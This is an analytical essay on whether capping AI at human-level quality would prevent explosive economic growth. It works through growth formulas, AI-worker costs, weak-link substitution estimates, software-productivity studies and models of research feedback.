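The last row is probably the most relevant to the size of the workforce. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares that growth with only a 2.6-fold increase in the chips' raw arithmetic. The two differ because running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips, which Li (2026) included in a new index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. A regulator who counted only arithmetic operations would have missed much of the year's growth.

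Better software also increases the number of AI workers that existing chips could run. Epoch finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a budget that pays for 1 million AI workers this year would pay for 13 million next year. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so multiplying the 13 by the growth in chips would count some hardware gains twice. The price of ordinary office work may also fall more slowly than the price of benchmark answers.

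A quality cap makes this trend more important, because developers who are barred from selling better systems can still compete to sell cheaper ones. The cap could also weaken the trend somewhat, since developers often train small, cheap models on the output of larger, better ones. Chan and colleagues expect that, once AI research is fully automated, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the automated research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

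The chips of 2025 and 2026 could run the equivalent of 50 to 250 million full-time workers, as estimated above. If the trend of 2.5-fold growth a year held, chips alone would raise that number to 3.6 billion, the size of the human labour force, in three to five years. This assumes all the chips run agents, which they won't, but using only a fifth of them for agents would delay the date by less than two years.

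Money may be the first limit on growth in computing power. Epoch AI puts investment in AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year. If spending had to rise in step with computing power, four more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would take it to about $39 trillion a year, roughly a third of the world's current output. Chips that do more per dollar would reduce that figure, perhaps by a lot, but only the AI workers' own earnings could plausibly cover the spending still needed.

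## Calculating growth when AI workers can be bought with their own output

A company that earns more from an AI worker than it paid for one can spend the surplus on another. To work out how fast an economy could grow this way, economists usually start from a formula like this:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^a × *L*^(1−a)

- *Y* is output, meaning everything the economy produces in a year.
- *K* is capital: machines, buildings and other equipment.
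- *L* is labour, counted in full-time workers.
- *A* is technology, which determines how much a given amount of capital and labour can produce.
- *a* is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly output depends on capital. It is about 0.3 in rich countries.

AI quality stays at human level in everything that follows, so *A* can rise through better factories, cheaper materials or new products, but not through smarter AI workers.

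### More machines for the same workers

If *a* is 0.3 and the number of workers stays the same, doubling the machines multiplies output by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Ten times as many machines would about double output, because there is a limit to how many machines each worker can use.

Reinvestment therefore eventually stops raising output per person, and investors can't fix this by buying more people. Suppose an economy reinvests 20 percent of its output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Once the capital is worth four years' output, the whole 20 percent goes on replacements (5 percent of 4 is 0.2). From then on, output per person rises only when technology improves.

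### Buying workers as well as machines

Now suppose that AI workers can do any job a person can, and that they are for sale. *L* then includes both people and AI workers, and money can increase it. An economy that doubles its machines and its workers doubles its output, since 2^0.3 × 2^0.7 = 2. Returns no longer diminish, and growth settles at a constant rate:

*g* = *s* × *R*

Here *s* is the share of net output that owners reinvest, and *R* is the net output that a dollar's worth of chips and machinery yields in a year. People still count towards *L*, but after enough doublings they make up a small part of the workforce and growth hardly depends on them.

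*Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) found that machines able to replace human labour could easily raise steady growth tenfold or more. In a 2001 version of the model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers first take the few jobs where they have the largest advantage, which raises human wages, and later take over most jobs, which can lower wages. Growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving. Much of the growth in Hanson's models therefore comes from computers getting cheaper, and none of it requires them to become smarter than people.

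### An example with a $100,000 unit

A unit made up of chips that run some AI workers and the machinery they use might cost $100,000 and earn $75,000 a year after electricity and repairs. If it lasts four years, the owner must set aside $25,000 a year to replace it, which leaves a net yield of $50,000 a year, or half the cost. An owner who reinvests half the yield adds 25 percent a year to the stock of units (0.5 × 0.5), and output grows at the same rate.

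If the owner reinvests the money as it comes in, output doubles in ln(2) / 0.25, or about 2.8 years. If the owner reinvests once a year, doubling takes about 3.1 years. The table keeps the net yield at $50,000 and varies the cost and the reinvested share.

| Cost of a unit | A quarter reinvested | Half reinvested | Three-quarters reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 2.5% (28 years) | 5% (14 years) | 7.5% (9 years) |
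| $200,000 | 6% (11 years) | 12.5% (5.5 years) | 19% (3.7 years) |
| $100,000 | 12.5% (5.5 years) | 25% (2.8 years) | 37.5% (1.8 years) |
| $50,000 | 25% (2.8 years) | 50% (1.4 years) | 75% (11 months) |

(Growth per year, with the doubling time in brackets.)

At $500,000 a unit, growth is close to what fast-growing countries already achieve, so the ability to buy workers doesn't guarantee unusually fast growth. Growth also depends heavily on how long the chips last. If the $100,000 unit lasted two years instead of four, replacements would take $50,000 of the $75,000, and growth would fall to 12.5 percent.

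The 25 percent growth rate also applies only to the AI part of the economy. If that part starts at 1 percent of output and everything else grows by 2 percent a year, the AI part takes about 20 years to reach half of output. Outside investors could shorten this considerably, but for a while an assessor might see the AI sector booming while the economy as a whole grows only a little faster than usual.

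### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put US economic figures into this model. They set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year and name three things that could drive it: a workforce that investors can expand quickly, technology that improves faster as the workforce grows, and a one-off jump in output when AI takes over existing work.

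For the expanding workforce, they assume AI that is as productive as the average American worker and technology that doesn't improve at all. If *c* is the cost in dollars of the computing for one AI worker and *s* is the share of total output that the economy invests, growth before wear and tear is

*g* = 1,262 × *s* × *c*^(−0.7)

The 1,262 comes from US output, employment and capital in 2019. At a saving rate of 20 percent, growth reaches 30 percent if an AI worker costs about $15,000, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate. They assume that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and that AI software is as efficient as the brain. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is 6 percent.

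Their cost estimate is probably too low for the method they used. They assumed chips that perform 4,000 trillion operations a second and achieve 40 percent of that in practice. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI used 2,000 trillion and 12 percent, which would raise the cost of a brain's worth of computing to about $100,000. But counting by tokens per task gives a much lower cost. By that count, OpenAI's 480,000 chips could run 3.5 million AI workers, or 600,000 in the unfavourable case. If a chip and its share of a data centre cost $50,000, each worker would cost about $7,000, or $40,000 in the unfavourable case.

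The other correction is for wear and tear, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as negligible. That is hard to defend for chips. If chips last about four years and other capital loses 5 percent of its value a year, wear takes roughly 19 percentage points off growth (0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 5).

| Basis of the cost | Cost per AI worker | Growth before wear, 20% saved | After wear, 20% saved | After wear, 40% saved |
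|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task, middle case | $7,000 | 51% | 32% | 84% |
| Brain, Erdil and Besiroglu | $15,000 | 30% | 11% | 41% |
| Tokens per task, unfavourable case | $40,000 | 15% | −4% | 11% |
| Brain, with Epoch AI's chip figures | $100,000 | 8% | −11% | −3% |

A negative figure means the AI workforce couldn't maintain itself at that saving rate, so the economy would still depend on people. Some East Asian countries have saved around 40 percent of their output.

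Growth varies widely across the rows, but lower costs raise it in every one. Each halving of the cost raises growth before wear by 62 percent (2^0.7 = 1.62). Even at the lower saving rate, two halvings would raise growth in the $40,000 case from −4 percent to about 21 percent. On benchmarks, the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by much more than half each year. The calculation leaves out robots, which would add to the cost of every AI worker that does physical work.

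Turning money into working chips also takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu model this as investment that responds gradually to savings. In the $100,000 example, an average delay of one year would reduce growth from 25 percent to about 21 percent, and a delay of four years would reduce it to about 15 percent.

The calculation has a weakness. Doubling the AI workforce doesn't double the number of consumers, as doubling the human population does, so the same number of people have to find a use for twice as much output. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, and think it would make explosive growth much harder if AI couldn't speed up research. But they reply that most people live far below the standard of the richest residents of their own country, and that raising them to it would multiply output many times over without new technology.

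### When technology improves as well

So far *A* has stayed constant. If better technology raises a $100,000 unit's output from $50,000 to $100,000 a year, an owner who reinvests half the output gets annual growth of 50 percent instead of 25. So when AI workers do research as well as production, growth speeds up, and the extra output pays for more research.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is how many times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the whole US economy, from work by Bloom and colleagues. Doubling cumulative research effort then raises *A* by 25 percent (2^0.32 = 1.25).

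Suppose that cumulative research effort doubles whenever output does. Each doubling of output then takes only 80 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 2.8 years, the next three take 2.2, 1.8 and 1.4 years, and output is 16 times as large after about eight years. At a constant growth rate, that would take about 11 years. Taken literally, the sequence reaches infinite output after 14 years, which economists call a singularity. That can't happen, so something outside the formula has to slow growth before then, and the formula can't be used to predict when.

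This acceleration doesn't require constant returns. Suppose some input, such as land, can't grow, so that doubling everything money can buy multiplies output by only 2^d, with *d* below 1. If *W* is the stock of everything money can buy, then:

1. Output is proportional to *A* × *W*^d.
2. *A* rises in proportion to *Y*^r, because research effort grows with output.
3. Combining these, *W* is proportional to *Y*^((1−r)/d).
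4. *W* grows at the rate *s* × *Y* / *W*, and *Y* / *W* rises with output only if (1 − *r*) / *d* is less than 1.

So growth accelerates if *r* + *d* is greater than 1, the condition Erdil and Besiroglu derive. With *r* at 0.32, *d* only has to be greater than about 0.68.

The value of 0.32 describes research by people, so it is a reasonable first guess for large numbers of human-quality AI researchers. However, copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do.

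The same process may explain much of economic history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that for most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more people as well as more capital and technology. More people had more ideas, which raised output again, and growth accelerated. Higher output stopped having this effect on population around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore the feedback, because richer investors can buy more of them. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI. Historians' data on early growth are poor, so the historical pattern is supporting evidence at best.

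The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that both forecasts draw on the "AK" model, in which output rises in proportion to accumulated capital. This fairly describes the $100,000 example and the calculation from the cost of AI workers. The objection is weaker against the argument from research, which still works when doubling the inputs multiplies output by only 1.6 (2^0.68).

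### A one-off jump in output

Handing existing work to AI could raise output a lot quickly, even if growth later returned to normal. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's cases, AI does 90 percent of tasks almost without limit, people and other scarce resources move to the remaining 10 percent, and output rises 100-fold. Growth would average 58 percent a year if this took ten years, more than 30 percent if it took less than about 17 years, and less than 10 percent if it took 50 years.

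Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the other two. The 100-fold figure depends heavily on how well plentiful work can substitute for scarce work, and nobody knows how small the remaining share of tasks would be.

### Nine reasons it might not happen

Erdil and Besiroglu also rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. The last column of the table adds how a quality cap would affect each objection.

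| Objection | Their reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Effect of a quality cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are huge, and a ban would have to be global and last for decades | 10–33% | Is itself a restriction, but leaves numbers free |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold, built-up land over 60-fold | 10–33% | None |
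| Automation spreads slowly | It would probably take 40 years at most, and the last tasks add the most | 10–33% | Strengthens it if hard tasks stay with people |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | This would have to hold back a large share of tasks | 10–33% | Weakens it if capped AI is easier to control |
| New ideas are too hard to find | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | 1–10% | Strengthens it if research needs better minds |
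| Official statistics miss the growth | Past estimates show little consistent bias | 10–33% | None |
| People prefer goods and services from people | The preference would have to cover a great deal of spending | 1–10% | None |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | None of them made labour something money can buy | 1–10% | None |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are very far away | 1–10% | None |

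If the nine objections were independent, and each of the five stronger ones had a 20 percent chance of being right and each of the four weaker ones a 5 percent chance, there would be a 27 percent chance that all nine are wrong (0.8^5 × 0.95^4). Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to be right or wrong together, because a large workforce that can get around one bottleneck can probably get around others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

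The row on reliability is a problem for supporters of a cap, because it means a cap could speed up deployment. If capped systems are as easy to control as supporters hope, companies will have less reason to keep a person watching each AI worker.

### Feedback between software, chips and the wider economy

Progress in one field of technology helps others, but models that treat technology as a single number leave this out. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which better software can speed up hardware research, and vice versa. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

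*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add up such loops. For each link in a loop, the assessor estimates how much a 1 percent rise in one quantity raises the next, in percent. The assessor then multiplies the estimates around each loop and adds the results for all the loops. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

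For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that software which is 1 percent better increases the amount of new software progress per year by 0.5 percent because researchers build on it, and by another 0.3 percent because the same chips can run more AI researchers. The total is 0.8 percent, which is below 1 percent, so progress gradually slows. If better software also leads to better chips and higher output, and these add 0.3 percent, the total is 1.1 percent and progress accelerates. An assessor who examined only AI companies would miss this last contribution and wrongly predict a slowdown.

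World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition more simply, as a requirement that every dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately return more than a dollar of output. Ordinary profit isn't enough to meet it. The $100,000 unit pays for itself in two years, yet growth in that example never rises above 25 percent. Growth accelerates only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

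In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough. But six years isn't a reliable estimate for a capped world, because the simulation follows recent trends in AI progress, which came partly from better models that a cap would forbid.

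In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the central loop is that better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the algorithms further. A quality cap stops this loop once systems reach the limit, but leaves the loops that run through cheaper AI workers, better chips and higher output. They estimate that even without a cap, the central loop is still too weak to sustain itself. For it to do so, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents arrived, although this figure has been increasing.

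### Data and savings during the transition

Most of these models assume that AI can already do the work. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study how the economy reaches that point when AI learns each task from data generated by production. With a fixed stock of capital, automation eventually becomes very slow. In their simulations, the automated share of tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of time, so it grows about as much from year 10 to year 100 as from year 1 to year 10.

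Once owners can reinvest, the same model produces unlimited growth in finite time, even if tasks depend strongly on one another and extra data helps less and less. Data doesn't wear out, so it keeps raising the productivity of capital, and the extra output buys more capital, which generates more data. Wages stagnate in the long run. If the model is right, a limit on the growth of computing power would change the outcome far more than the difficulty of learning individual tasks would. But capital in the model keeps getting more productive at tasks it has already taken over, which under a quality cap could happen only through lower costs.

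Automation also has to be funded from savings, and Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that some of those savings come from the workers it replaces. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it can destroy part of its own funding. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and AI labour alone can pay for further automation.

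Suppose an economy has an income of 100 and needs to invest 20 to keep automating. Owners receive 40 and save 40 percent of it, while workers receive 60 and save 10 percent. The owners save 16, so the other 4 must come from the workers, who save 6. If AI then shifts 20 of income from workers to owners, the owners save 24 and can fund the investment alone. Even if output fell to 95 and the owners bore the whole loss, they would still save 22. Edhan and Hellman find that, in general, automation can become better able to fund itself while output falls, provided enough income moves to owners.

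The $100,000 example assumes that breakaway has already happened. Before then, a recession, a tax or a collapse in AI share prices could interrupt reinvestment, and governments would have more influence over the pace than afterward.

### Which assumptions a quality cap would break

The result assumes that AI can fully substitute for human labour, that the cost per AI worker stays constant or falls, and that output continues to be reinvested. If any of these assumptions fails, growth can still be faster than today, but the argument as it stands no longer supports lasting explosive growth.

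A quality cap has little effect on reinvestment. Owners will keep buying AI workers as long as the workers earn more than they cost, whether or not better ones exist. Costs can also still fall under a cap. The strictest rule, under which AI may never beat the best person at any task, would raise costs at first. If it doubled the cost of a worker's worth of output, growth before subtracting wear would fall by 38 percent (2^−0.7 = 0.62), and one more halving of computing costs would make up for it.

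Whether AI can substitute for human workers depends on where the cap lies. A cap at the level of top experts violates none of the three assumptions, although physical work still needs robots. If AI is capped at the level of the median worker, the substitution assumption fails for the hardest jobs, including much of the research that raises *A*.

The formula gives a rough idea of how the return on chips and machinery would fall if some work could only be done by people. Suppose that technology stops improving and that such work accounts for 10 percent of output, which gives it an exponent of 0.1 in the formula. The return on a dollar of chips and machinery then halves when their stock has grown about 1,000-fold and output about 500-fold. If people's share is 30 percent, the return halves when the stock has grown only about tenfold and output about fivefold.

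That is probably too optimistic about a median-worker cap, because in the formula, abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work. If a drug company had a million AI chemists but nobody who could judge which compounds were worth testing, the extra chemists might add almost nothing.

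## Checking for tasks that hold growth back

To allow for shortages like the drug company's, economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to another, σ is roughly the percentage by which firms shift from the first to the second. The growth formula used so far has a σ of 1. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, so every task is essential and the scarcest one limits output. An essential task that stays slow or scarce is called a weak link.

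### Unlimited code and a fixed number of checkers

Suppose a software company writes code and checks it, and each task accounts for half of its costs. If *X* is the amount of writing and *Z* the amount of checking, and both are 1 today, output is

*Y* = (0.5 × *X*^(−*k*) + 0.5 × *Z*^(−*k*))^(−1/*k*), where *k* = (1 − σ) / σ

When σ is 0.5, *k* is 1. If AI writes ten times as much code and the same people check it, output is 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82.

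| Code written (today = 1) | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited |

As the amount of code grows without limit, its term in the formula approaches zero. The term for checking stays at 0.5, so when σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 2.

More generally, if AI does tasks that make up a share *s* of all costs, without limit, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

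(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets σ at 0.3. (This is Charles Jones, not the Jones of *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*.) At that value, unlimited software would raise US output by less than 1 percent, because software is only about 2 percent of the economy. Work that people could do remotely on a computer is perhaps a third of the economy, and an unlimited amount of it would raise output by about 19 percent (1.5^0.43 = 1.19; Jones and Tonetti give 18).

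Their case for a low σ rests partly on studies of how well machines replace workers, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and partly on the history of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But computing became cheap faster than businesses found uses for it, so the share of US business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent.

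However, the 19 percent figure assumes that people who lose their work to AI do nothing else. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and spends the time on strategy and understanding the client. If everyone whose remote work AI took over moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the labour available for those jobs would double. Output would rise by about 48 percent, even with σ at 0.3.

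Moving people to different work matters more as AI takes over more tasks. The next table starts from a simplified economy where people do everything and all tasks are equally important.

| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Output if people don't move (σ = 0.3) | Output if people move to the other tasks (σ = 0.3) | The same with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 100 |
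| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 400 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 10,000 |

(The last column includes the 100-fold jump from Erdil and Besiroglu's example.)

So weak links keep output finite, but the limit may be very high. A 27-fold rise over ten years is growth of 39 percent a year, and over 50 years it is about 7 percent a year. The speed depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks and whether people can do the ones that remain. If AI is capped at the level of a median worker, it is doubtful that people can do them, since most displaced office workers can't become leading researchers.

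### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed of automation from US history. In their account, a firm replaces a worker with a machine at the moment when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. This leads to a simple sum for growth in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital:

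productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

For the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was −0.1 percent a year, capital's share was 0.35, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. That gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, nearly all of it from the machines.

Most of the inputs come from official statistics, but no agency records what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle perform, and to estimate how automated each was at different dates. By this measure, machines did a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over roughly 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

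In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That seems fair, because if the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The data would then give little reason to credit automation with past growth.

The best-known result is that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, private business would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth. The loss is large because machines would have been limited to the same third of tasks. It is 57 percent if σ is 0.1, and more than 100 percent if σ is 0.5. For agriculture, with automation also frozen in 1950, the loss is only 28 percent.

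This is a fairly close historical parallel to a cap that keeps AI out of certain work. AI could keep getting cheaper at everything it already did, and the economy would still lose most of its long-run productivity growth. But a human-level cap would let AI take over a very large set of tasks before the freeze began.

### Growth of 2.5 percent or an explosion in 2060

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation and research speed each other up. They run the model with two rates of improvement for machines.

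In the first simulation, machines everywhere keep improving as fast as they have in private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without any acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

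A short calculation shows most of the difference. If machines take over *x* percent of the remaining human tasks each year, people improve by 0.5 percent a year and the economy starts with total growth of 3 percent, the strength of the feedback is approximately

(0.5 + *x* / 0.7) / 3

Growth eventually explodes if the value is above 1, which corresponds to a threshold rate of 1.75. The private-business rate of 1.7 gives 0.98, and the computer rate of 4 gives 2.1. The historical rate is too close to the threshold, and too uncertain, for us to know which side the economy is on. But near the threshold, growth accelerates so slowly that the acceleration makes little difference for decades.

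All these figures come from version 0.4 of March 2026, which carries a warning that the numbers may change, and they have since changed. In May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed growth reaching 13 percent in a revised version of the fast simulation, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere". Jones and Tonetti released a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November 2026, which is the better source for the final figures. The broad pattern of slow acceleration has held through the revisions so far, but I would not put much weight on any particular date.

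### Whether automation will stay slow

Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak about the model, objects that both simulations assume slow automation. The data behind them end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many different jobs. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for several more decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outdo people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and σ for human labour would no longer matter.

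The main disagreement seems to be about the timing of automation. Machines already do 81 percent of tasks on Jones and Tonetti's measure. If the human share shrank by 1.7 percent a year, it would take about 79 years to fall from 19 percent to 5 percent. At 4 percent a year it would take 33 years, and at 20 percent less than seven. AI workers that could do almost any job might well push the rate far above any in the historical record, so neither simulation describes a world with such workers. Whether robots will be ready by 2030 is much less certain.

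Other economists accept rapid progress in AI but expect the economy to respond slowly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, but call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4 to 5 percent. In the journal version of his article, Jones also thinks growth could exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. (Jones finished the article before joining Anthropic in June 2026.) These cautious forecasts are still at least double the 2 percent growth Americans are used to.

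### Which weak links a cap leaves in place

A quality cap matters to this argument only if it keeps AI from doing some essential tasks. If capped AI and robots can do every essential task, human labour no longer limits growth, and the case for slow growth has to rest on another limit, such as land or energy. If they can do most essential tasks but not all, the remaining ones limit output however many AI workers there are.

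The cost of an AI worker matters too. Suppose an AI clerk first becomes as good as a human clerk when both cost $50,000 a year. Replacing the human saves nothing. If cheaper computing then halves the AI clerk's cost, the employer saves $25,000 a year, although the AI clerk is no better than before. Jones and Tonetti's model counts this as an improvement in machines, so automation keeps producing gains under a cap on quality as long as costs fall. If costs were frozen as well, the annual saving would stay at whatever it was when the AI clerk first matched the human.

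| | Cost per AI worker keeps falling | Cost per AI worker is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Capped AI can do every task | Growth can keep accelerating until some physical resource runs short | One gain in productivity, then steady growth from reinvestment |
| Capped AI can do most tasks | Large gains that shrink with each further fall in cost | One gain, then growth at about the pace of the remaining human work |

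The first table shows how the gains from more code shrink. With σ at 0.5, going from 1 to 10 units of code raises output by 82 percent, going from 10 to 100 adds another 9 percent, and all further increases combined add 1 percent.

A cap that leaves a few tasks to people may also take a long time to have a visible effect. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the path with some permanently human tasks is indistinguishable for 75 years from the path with full automation. Growth only later falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. So this type of cap can limit the eventual transformation without slowing its early decades.

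The cap would also come under growing pressure, because scarce work is well paid. In the software company with σ at 0.5, checking code earns half of the income at first. Once AI writes ten times as much code, checking earns 91 percent. Anyone who could sell an AI that checks code would be competing for nearly all of the industry's income, but a median-worker cap might forbid such an AI.

Weak links don't slow everything down. As Jones points out, damage to a single essential link can be very costly, so the harms from AI may arrive sooner than the benefits. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports an example from Jones and Tonetti's model. If tasks worth 1 percent of the economy become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if they become a tenth as productive, output falls by 68 percent. The formula gives almost the same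 fall when σ is 0.2:

(0.01 × 10^4 + 0.99)^(−1/4) = 0.32

With σ at 0.3, the fall is 39 percent. Both figures describe the immediate effect, before anyone finds a way around the damage. A quality cap doesn't protect against such damage, because capable human hackers can already attack essential systems and a cap would allow very many AI hackers of the same quality.

### More code, few extra releases

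AI has already sped up one part of software development, which is writing code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared similar developers before and after they adopted AI tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent.

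Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, developers worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. They estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the value Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy.

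These results fit the two-task formula surprisingly well if one task is writing code and the other is everything between writing and release. With σ at 0.25 and writing at about 57 percent of the cost, a 2.8-fold rise in code written produces a 1.3-fold rise in releases. Even unlimited code would then raise releases by only 33 percent. This rough calculation suggests that further gains have to come mostly from the other steps.

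The study is good evidence about AI that works alongside people who still review and approve the results, but weaker evidence about AI workers that could also do the reviewing and approving. Companies have also had little time to reorganise around the newest tools.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect reorganisation of this kind to determine how fast AI transforms society. They think AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but people and organisations will change more slowly. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to establish safety. They treat such a bottleneck as a starting point for analysis and ask whether computer simulation or different rules could make testing faster.

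The effect of a cap also depends on whether smarter AI would remove the bottleneck. Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven to test. Unlimited human-level AI chemists could cut the ten years to seven at best. If smarter AI couldn't shorten the tests either, the drug would take seven years with or without a cap. But if smarter AI could predict side effects well enough for regulators to accept trials half as long, the cap would add three and a half years.

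## Judging how far numbers can replace quality in research

Smarter AI might shorten a seven-year drug trial that human-level chemists could not shorten, however many worked on it. It matters a great deal how common such cases are, because research sets the long-run pace of technology. If large numbers of AI researchers capped at human quality can do what better ones would, the cap slows technology very little. Most of the evidence concerns research on AI itself, which AI companies are already automating.

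### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. Here it is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work of a fixed quality one chip yields.
- *R* is research effort, counted in researchers working at the same time.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast.
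- β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29 percent unless more researchers join.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the extra researchers speed progress up by a factor of 1.52, but ideas also become harder to find, which slows it by a factor of 1.41. Progress ends up about 7 percent faster. With λ at 0.4, it would be about 7 percent slower. So progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ / β, are above 1. If the acceleration sustains itself with no extra chips or people, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

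The AI researchers in this calculation never get smarter. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says this kind of model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also use the research to make AI more intelligent and would presumably do both. A quality cap removes that second option, so the lower bound for uncapped AI is a fairly direct description of capped AI. Much of the published modelling therefore fits a capped world better than the uncapped one it was meant for.

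### The time one cycle takes

When *r* is above 1, the equation gives infinite efficiency at a finite date. Ord argues that this comes partly from treating the feedback as continuous. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, test it and put it into use before the AI researchers benefit. If the length of this cycle, which Ord calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any period, and efficiency stays finite however much each cycle adds.

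Ord illustrates the infinite case with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take a year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, only five fit into the same four years, so speed rises 32-fold. After that it rises at a steady 16-fold a year, which is still extremely fast.

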